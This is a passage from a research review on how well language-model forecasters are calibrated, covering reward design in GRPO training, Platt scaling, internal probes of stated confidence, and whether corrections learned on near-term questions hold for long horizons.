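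The logarithmic reward differs from the Brier reward mainly for very likely and very unlikely events. The Brier score penalizes a forecast of 10% when the true chance is 2% as much as a forecast of 58% when the true chance is 50%. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error four times as much as the second. Many short-deadline questions have true chances this low, so the logarithmic reward might be a better choice for them.

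The logarithmic reward's advantage over the Brier reward in calibration is uncertain. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with each reward. The calibration errors were 0.031, 0.034 and 0.063 with the logarithmic reward, and 0.059, 0.065 and 0.073 with the Brier reward. The average Brier scores were almost identical, at 0.165 and 0.166 respectively.

They also estimated that, for both rewards, about 60% of the improvement came from correcting the general level of the forecasts. The untrained model gave too few low probabilities to events that mostly don't happen, and training lowered its forecasts. With the Brier reward, most of the rest came from better use of information, while with the logarithmic reward, more came from reducing random variation between answers.

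Correcting the general level of a model's forecasts is valuable, but the right size of the correction depends on the horizon, since more events happen by a later deadline. Turtel and colleagues don't give results by horizon. They know the forecast date and closing date of every question, so they could easily split the 965 questions into three groups by the time between those dates. Each group would have about 320 questions, enough to detect an average bias of roughly five percentage points.

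### A step that changes the rewarded probability

After subtracting the group's average reward, standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. All the trained models in the tables above were trained without this step. The division puts easy and hard questions on the same scale, which is useful in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. In forecasting, it can give a model the most reward for stating a probability other than its actual estimate.

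In the earlier example with four answers, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers gives the small gains from a confident success more weight relative to the large penalties for a confident mistake. The average advantages become −0.66 for an answer of 60%, −0.03 for 70%, +0.32 for 80% and +0.38 for 90%. Training therefore favours an answer of 90%, even though the event has a 70% chance.

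Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive the probability that this step rewards. For a yes/no question with a true chance of q, it is approximately

(q / s₁) / (q / s₁ + (1 − q) / s₀)

where s₁ is the standard deviation of the rewards if the event happens and s₀ is the standard deviation if it doesn't. In the example, this is 87%. The distortion depends on what the model already says. If its four answers had been 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the rewarded probability would have been 44%, well below the true 70%. The formula assumes a large group of answers based on the same evidence, and it describes one step of training rather than the final model.

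Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already shown that the division can make models overconfident about yes/no outcomes, and that the problem largely disappears without it. For example, with the division, 39.3% of the DeepSeek model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. It gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" 20 times or more at a press appearance. Without the division, only 7.9% of its forecasts were that extreme, but some of its answers switched between English and Chinese or contained gibberish. Turtel and colleagues made such text less common by penalizing it.

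Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, with and without the division. The division made forecasts steadily worse during training, under both the Brier and the logarithmic reward, but hardly changed how often the model's preferred answer was right. The forecasts mainly lost reliability, because the probabilities became too extreme. These results also pool all forecast horizons.

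A developer who looked only at the share of correct answers would miss this damage. The same setting could explain why some models trained to reason are overconfident, although these experiments tested only models trained to forecast.

### Training on the same event at several dates

Ye and colleagues report one result broken down by forecast horizon. Their method, AlphaBet, has the model forecast each event on several dates before it is settled, searching only the news available on each date. They trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events, for a total of 3,965 event-date pairs. For comparison, they trained another version with one date per event, and they divided those dates evenly among early, middle and late ones. Both versions had the same number of training updates.

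The version with several dates had a better Brier score at every forecast distance, and its advantage grew further ahead. The scores use the original 0 to 2 scale because many questions have more than two possible answers.

| Time until the event is settled | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Under 3 days | 0.017 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| Over 14 days | 0.072 |

This is the best evidence so far that training can help more with distant events than with near ones, though "distant" here means a few weeks. But the figures don't show whether the model's forecasts of distant events became less confident or better informed. Ye and colleagues could find out by splitting each improvement into reliability and resolution. The version with several dates was also trained on almost four times as many different situations. Training on 3,965 separate events with one date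 each would show whether it matters that the dates belong to the same event.

Another of their experiments suggests that a lack of caution was part of the problem. They gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, so that differences in searching could not affect the result. The trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. With no articles, it still did better, scoring 0.765 compared with 0.801 for the untrained model. Giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771 on this benchmark. A well-calibrated forecaster can't do worse than that on average, so the untrained model was probably overconfident when it had little information, though the margins of error overlap. Forecasters of distant events often have little information too.

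Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air using the method of Chandak and colleagues. Its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX, but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on their own benchmark. They suggest that the model had learned to forecast from articles selected for it, and so did too little research when it had to search for itself. It averaged 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model.

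### Correcting probabilities afterwards

It is also possible to leave the model unchanged and adjust its answers. The most common method is Platt scaling, which turns a stated probability p into

p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × ln(p / (1 − p)) − b))

The number a controls how extreme the forecasts are. A value above 1 moves them towards 0% and 100%, and a value below 1 moves them towards 50%. The number b raises or lowers all the forecasts, which is useful if a model says "yes" too readily. When b is zero, the formula has a simpler form:

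p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

| Stated probability | After scaling with a = 0.5 | After scaling with a = √3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 67% |
| 70% | 60% | 81% |
| 90% | 75% | 98% |

Researchers can learn a and b from settled questions by choosing the values that give the best score. For a forecaster who says 80% and 20% when the correct probabilities are 70% and 30%, the best a is 0.61. Isotonic regression, another learned method, replaces the stated probabilities with the frequencies observed in past data, without reversing the order of any two forecasts. It can correct more complicated errors than Platt scaling, but needs more data to do so reliably.

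In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on 498 yes/no questions from ForecastBench. In their system, developed at the investment firm Bridgewater, ten copies of a model separately research each question. A supervising model looks into their disagreements, and Platt scaling then adjusts the result. Without any correction, the average of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140.

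| Correction | Fixed in advance | Learned on the same benchmark | Learned on a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | not applicable | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight-line fit | not applicable | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The fixed version sets a to √3, or about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts. It did almost as well as Platt scaling fitted to other questions in the same benchmark. When the researchers fitted the correction on a different benchmark, about half the improvement disappeared. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists calibration under changed conditions as a task for future research, and a longer forecast horizon is one such change.

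Alur and colleagues use the same a at every horizon and report only pooled scores. Their second benchmark would allow a breakdown by horizon, because each of its 322 prediction-market questions has forecasts at five dates. For markets open longer than three months, these are 1, 7, 30, 60 and 90 days before the close. However, the researchers counted back from the date each market actually settled, so events that happened early would distort the comparison.

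### Whether models hedge too much

Alur and colleagues conclude that language models "hedge too much and are too cautious", probably because of the training that makes them helpful to users. In their example, a model gives a 60% probability to an event that has an 85% chance of happening. They found that changing the prompt did little to correct this. Their conclusion that models are too cautious seems to contradict the evidence that models' 90% ranges contain far fewer than 90% of outcomes.

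Their two published examples are weak evidence of hedging. In one, OpenAI's o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. The index did rise, but o3 had estimated that it rises in about 61% of months, so 60% was a reasonable forecast. In the other, o3 lowered the chance that a swimming record would survive the next month from 98% to 97%, to allow for unknown risks. This is hedging, but a one-point change near the end of the scale barely changes the Brier score.

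The stronger evidence is that more extreme forecasts scored better. The best value of a was 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster, but it was also as high as 1.72 for the median forecasts of human superforecasters, who are not known for excessive caution. This is probably because both sets of forecasts combine several opinions, which moves the result towards the middle. Suppose that a kind of event happens 80% of the time, and that for each event, seven copies of a model say 99% and three say 20%. The average is about 75%, which is slightly too cautious, even though all ten forecasts were much too extreme. Making the average more extreme would help here, even though the same change would make the individual forecasts worse.

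The best a for an average is therefore weak evidence of whether a single answer is too cautious. The single answers in Alur and colleagues' tests may have been too cautious, but Alur and colleagues don't report the best a for them. In a different study, Nel's five models were overconfident on yes/no questions when each answered alone. If a model is overconfident, so that events it gives 90% happen 80% of the time, applying a = √3 would turn 90% into 98% and worsen the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.19.

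The wording of yes/no questions can also hide ranges that are too narrow. For example, a model might expect no change in a price on average and estimate its typical error at 5%, when the true figure is 10%. If errors follow a normal distribution, its ranges are half as wide as they should be. It would still correctly give a 50% chance that the price will rise, but it would give a 2% chance that the price will rise by more than 10%, when the right answer is 16%. ForecastBench has many questions about whether a number will rise, so a model could do well on them even if its ranges are far too narrow.

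Models may also give ranges that are inconsistent with their yes/no forecasts. A cautious model can move a probability towards 50%, but a range has no equivalent midpoint, and widening it slightly at each end does little to allow for a large surprise. Researchers could test for this inconsistency by asking one model for a 90% range and, in separate sessions, for the chance that the same quantity will fall below the low end and the chance that it will rise above the high end. Each answer should be about 5%. If each is 15%, the range is too narrow by the model's own estimate, and the researchers would know this before the outcome. Repeating the questions for dates a month, a year and three years ahead would show whether the inconsistency grows with the horizon.

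## Whether a correction learned on near questions holds for far ones

No published study appears to have trained a language model on short-term questions and then measured its calibration on questions a year or more ahead. Whether the training would carry over depends partly on why models are overconfident. They may generally overstate their confidence, which training on short-term questions could correct. Or they may underestimate how much the world can change in several years, which short-term questions may not correct. Results from forecasting models trained on numbers instead of text give some reason to doubt that the training would carry over, because corrections shared by all horizons worked much less well at individual horizons than overall.

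### Habit or missing knowledge

Overconfidence may be a habit of expression, where the model has enough information to give a sensible range but writes one that is too narrow. Training could change this without teaching the model anything new about the world. Alternatively, the model may lack knowledge, so it misjudges how much the quantity varies or does not account for how much time will pass. The two explanations predict different results when researchers change the topic, the answer format or the information in the prompt.

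| What changes | If it is a habit | If knowledge is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Ranges are too narrow by a similar proportion on every topic | Ranges are about right for well-documented quantities, such as share prices, and too narrow for obscure ones |
| Format | The model gives a 90% range but, when asked separately, puts the chance of an outcome above it at 15% | The model puts the chance of an outcome above its range at about 5% |
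| Information | Stating the quantity's past variability and the number of days left changes little | The same information largely corrects the ranges |

Both could be true of the same model. Habitual overconfidence could also get worse as the forecast date gets further away, for example if a model writes similar ranges for every date. A correction learned on near questions may then be too small for far ones.

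### Evidence for a habit

The best evidence comes from reading a model's internal state instead of its written answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used probes, small classifiers that estimate from the network's internal values the chance that the model's answer is right. They tested an eight-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting. When it stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The probe was better calibrated, with an error of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for stated confidence.

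The improvement was larger for two general-purpose models. Without changing the models, the probe reduced the calibration error from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air.

This doesn't prove that the models had well-calibrated estimates they failed to report, because Sarfati and colleagues trained the probes on outcomes, and a probe could have learned from them how often the model is wrong. For the forecasting model, the probe was no better than stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.756 against 0.758). It did better only because its probabilities were better scaled, and adjusting the stated confidence might have worked just as well. The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

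Stated confidence also responded little to things that should have affected it. A larger version of the forecasting model gave almost the same confidence whether it had to answer immediately or could reason first. When Sarfati and colleagues increased the randomness of the smaller version's answers until the answers often disagreed with one another, it still stated about 50% confidence and was right about 37% of the time.

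Some training gains carry over to unfamiliar questions. Turtel and colleagues found better calibration on Metaculus questions after training on questions written by a program, and Chandak and colleagues also found better calibration on tests outside forecasting. But a correction can help much less when the questions change. On news questions from Al Jazeera, the probe's calibration error was 0.140, three times its original level, though still below the 0.178 for stated confidence.

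Ye and colleagues separate two reasons for a poor forecast. The information gap comes from failing to find relevant articles, and the reporting gap comes from stating the wrong probability given the articles found. As the previous section described, their trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one given the same articles. Giving four models the articles the trained model found, instead of those the untrained model found, improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, so better reporting mattered more than better searching. But the reporting gap comes from missing knowledge as well as habit. A model with the right articles will still state the wrong probability if it hasn't learned how often strikes follow failed talks.

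### Evidence for missing knowledge

Sarfati and colleagues also found errors that better expression could not fix. When the model's immediate answer was wrong, the right answer was usually not among its candidate answers. Reasoning corrected only 4% of these errors and led to the same wrong answer in 72% of cases. Sarfati and colleagues call the confident errors "genuine ignorance". The smaller model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they did not. Articles written ten years before an event will seldom mention its outcome.

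In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the returns of large American companies from 1 to 126 trading days ahead. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards predicting both the direction and the size of the move. The table shows how much rescaling an untrained model's forecasts (multiplying them by a constant) improved the score, compared with training the model fully.

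| Forecasts from the smaller model | Score | Correlation between predicted and actual size of move |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.0 | 0.06 |
| Multiplied by one number | 31.6 | 0.06 |
| Multiplied by a different number at each horizon | 34.2 | 0.11 |
| Fully trained | 47.0 | 0.31 |

Adjusting for the horizon helped, but most of the improvement required training. Multiplying every forecast by the same number cannot help the model predict which shares will move the most.

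The forecasts were single best guesses, so the results don't measure stated uncertainty. Guo and colleagues describe the untrained forecasts as too small, but the best guess for a share's return is usually close to zero even when a large move is likely. They kept only tasks where the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened. The trained model scored 46.5 on the 130 tasks they selected from the last test period, but 25.9 on all 412 candidates. They trained the model on every horizon in the test, so the study doesn't show whether training on near forecasts helps with far ones.

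*CHAIN* (2026) gives similar evidence for probabilities. Adjusting the models' answers afterwards left a larger calibration error than the paper's method, which has the model work through causes and timing before it answers.

### Why ten-year questions are hard to train on

If a model makes a ten-year forecast in December 2026, nobody can grade it until December 2036. Xu and colleagues call the rewards for forecasting "sparse and delayed" even on ordinary questions. Developers therefore have to train on short questions, or on old ones whose answers may have leaked into the model's training data. Market prices provide a signal sooner, but Xu and colleagues warn that they can reflect thin trading, herding or traders' mistakes.

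A model trained only on old text could be tested on long-range questions whose answers are already known. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. They calculated how improbable short descriptions of historical events were under the model. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, they report that events after 1930 were more improbable, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and that the increase then levelled off.

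This does not yet measure calibration. A description of a television broadcast, for example, would look improbable partly because the word "television" was rare in 1930. According to a commenter in jekude's forum thread *Talkie*, the developers also acknowledge that some later text got into the training data. Levine and his co-developers plan further tests of how forecasting gets worse at longer horizons.

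### A correction that works at 30 days

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% ranges for a quantity that follows a random walk. The ranges should widen with the square root of the horizon, but the forecaster widens them with the fourth root. At 16 times the horizon, the ranges are twice as wide when they should be four times as wide.

A researcher multiplies all the ranges by one number, chosen so that they contain 90% of outcomes at 30 days. At any other horizon h, measured in days, the corrected ranges are the right width multiplied by

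(h/30)^(1/4) / (h/30)^(1/2) = (h/30)^(−1/4)

At 360 days, the ranges are 54% as wide as they should be. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that errors are normally distributed.

| Horizon | Coverage after the correction | Further change in width needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 98% | × 0.70 |
| 30 days | 90% | none |
| 90 days | 79% | × 1.32 |
| 360 days | 62% | × 1.86 |
| 3,600 days | 38% | × 3.31 |

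The correction therefore has to depend on the horizon. A researcher could estimate how the necessary correction grows between 7 and 90 days and extend the pattern to longer horizons. With 100 independent questions at each of 7, 30 and 90 days, the extended correction would give coverage of between about 82% and 96% at 360 days, and between about 74% and 98% at 3,600 days.

Even these figures hold only if the same pattern continues. If the quantity instead returns to its mean, so that the right width stops growing after 30 days, the forecaster's own widening and the correction would together make the ranges 11 times too wide at 3,600 days. It may not be possible to tell from near questions alone whether the quantity behaves this way.

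### Models trained on series of numbers

Researchers have measured calibration by horizon in time series foundation models. Developers train these models on large collections of number series, such as electricity use and sales, and the models can forecast new series without further training. Researchers can start forecasts from many past dates in a long series, which gives them plenty of outcomes at every horizon.

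In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five of these models on six datasets, including hourly product reviews, blood glucose and monthly patents. The models gave nine percentiles for each future value, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers compared each percentile with the share of outcomes that fell below it, and averaged the gaps. For example, if 80% of outcomes fall below the 90th percentile, the gap is 0.10. The average gap grew as the models forecast further ahead, but on several datasets it was still around 0.05 or lower at 64 steps. On the patents data, all the models were overconfident.

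How a model produces a long forecast made a large difference. Some models forecast a limited block of steps, add the result to the data as if it had happened, and then forecast the next block. If a model adds only its central forecast, it discards the uncertainty from earlier blocks. If it forecast a random walk in blocks of 16 steps, its range at step 64 would reflect only 16 steps of uncertainty. The range would be half as wide as it should be, and a 90% range would contain 59% of outcomes.

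A model that forecasts block by block can keep more of the uncertainty by continuing separately from each of several percentiles or by generating many random paths. Adler and colleagues found that all the block-by-block models were still overconfident at long range. Random paths gave better calibration than separate percentiles, and longer blocks helped with both methods. With separate percentiles and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the share of outcomes falling within the forecast ranges was often at least 15 percentage points too low. Two models that forecast the whole period at once were not significantly overconfident or underconfident.

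*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests 14 models on 55 datasets. When calibration error was measured separately at each horizon and then averaged, it was 40% higher than when all horizons were pooled, because pooling let errors at different horizons partly cancel out.

The study also proves a limit on how much a shared correction can help. Suppose that 98% of outcomes fall below a model's 90th percentile at a near horizon and 82% at a far one. The pooled figure is exactly 90%, but the average error is 8 points. A shared correction moves both figures in the same direction, so it can't bring them both to 90%. At best, it can reduce the average error to half of the part hidden by pooling. Pooling hides all 8 points here, so the average error can't fall below 4 points.

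The researchers learned a shared correction from the earliest fifth of the data and applied it to the rest. It reduced the pooled error by 37% but the average error at individual horizons by only 19%. The part of the error that pooling hides grew by 24%. This can happen when ranges are too narrow at every horizon, especially the far ones, because a shared correction that widens them all makes the near ranges too wide before the far ones are wide enough.

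The correction also worked less well on later data. When the researchers instead learned it from randomly chosen dates, it reduced the pooled error by 67%. For a language model trained on past questions, the correction has to work on later dates as well as at longer horizons.

### Corrections made for each horizon

Statisticians can fit a separate correction at each horizon, which avoids the problem of sharing one across horizons. *conformalForecast* (2026) describes a software package with several methods for doing this using past forecast errors. In an example with data from New South Wales, the methods differed most in how fast their forecast ranges widened, and the one with the narrowest ranges at the two longest horizons did not have the best scores there. All such methods need past outcomes at each horizon they correct, and these are not available for a language model's ten-year forecasts.

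A correction may also be specific to one model. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tests a model that predicts a robot's movements. Multipliers learned separately for each horizon from nine recorded episodes worked on a tenth episode at all six horizons tested. But multipliers learned from one model did not work on another. The same limitation would be a serious problem for language models, because developers release new ones every few months and learning a one-year multiplier takes at least a year.

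Hospital data provide an example with probabilities instead of ranges. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts a patient's condition in six-hour steps, using each prediction to make the next. Simple classifiers then use the predicted condition to estimate the chance of outcomes such as sepsis or a transfer to intensive care. The researchers adjusted these probabilities with Platt scaling, then tested the adjustment unchanged on other patients. The calibration error generally grew as the predictions extended from one step (six hours) to ten (60 hours).

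The paper doesn't report whether the probabilities became too extreme or too cautious. It is also unclear whether the researchers fitted one adjustment for all distances or a separate one for each. If they used a single adjustment, the result resembles the fourth-root example. If they used separate ones, the growing error must have another cause, such as less reliable predictions of the patient's condition.

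Time series models are only an analogy for language models. Most of them learn by fitting a full distribution of numbers to the outcomes, which Adler and colleagues suggest is why they are not generally overconfident. A language model writes its range as text, and most of its training rewards other things. It can also answer a question about 2036 without forecasting every month in between, so its errors need not build up in the same way. They might if it reasons through a scenario year by year and treats each guess as settled, but studies of time series models can't show whether that happens.

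Time series models also learn from thousands of similar cases. A heart rate record contains many examples of what can happen in the next minute. There are far fewer examples of how international borders change over ten years.

### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would train a model only on questions that look less than 90 days ahead, then ask it for forecasts at 30 days, 90 days and a year or more. The far questions should cover the same quantities as the near ones, so that only the distance changes. Researchers would compare five sets of forecasts:

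1. the untrained model's forecasts
2. the same forecasts after a single correction learned on near questions
3. the same forecasts after a correction that grows with the horizon, estimated from the near questions
4. the trained model's forecasts
5. superforecasters' answers to the same questions on the same day

If training on near questions is enough, the trained model's 90% ranges will contain about 90% of outcomes on questions a year ahead. If the model has only learned to widen every range by the same proportion, that share will fall as the horizon lengthens, as in the fourth-root example. If the correction that grows with the horizon works as well as training, developers could use it instead. The superforecasters' results would show whether only models fall short at one year.

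Half the prompts could state the quantity's past variability and the number of days left, to help separate habit from missing knowledge. If this information improved the forecasts a lot, that would suggest the model lacked it or had failed to use it. With 200 independent questions, the standard error of 90% coverage is about two percentage points, small enough to easily detect a fall to 62%. But one recession could affect many of the answers, so the forecasts should start on several dates.

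Ye and colleagues have the closest existing result. Their training on several dates per event helped most when the event was more than 14 days away. But they trained and tested on similar distances, so they did not test whether a correction learned on near questions holds for far ones. Turtel and colleagues could run a small version of that test with the questions they used to compare scoring rules, by training on horizons of 7 to 30 days and testing on horizons of 60 to 90 days.

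Researchers could also run a one-year version now, because the one-year outcomes for the superforecasters' 2024 answers on ForecastBench are already known. The two Qwen models in the Polymarket test have training data that ends around October 2023. Researchers could train one of them on short-term questions settled between then and July 2024, then ask it the superforecasters' questions, giving it only articles from before their deadline. This would detect only large errors, because there are about 100 superforecaster forecasts at the one-year horizon, and all are probabilities instead of ranges.

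Researchers could test ranges with a newer model. GLM-4.5-Air came out in July 2025, so they could train it on questions settled between August and October 2025 and then ask it for forecasts dated November 2025. The one-year outcomes are now known, but researchers could compare the model's ranges with superforecasters' only if somebody had collected those at the time.
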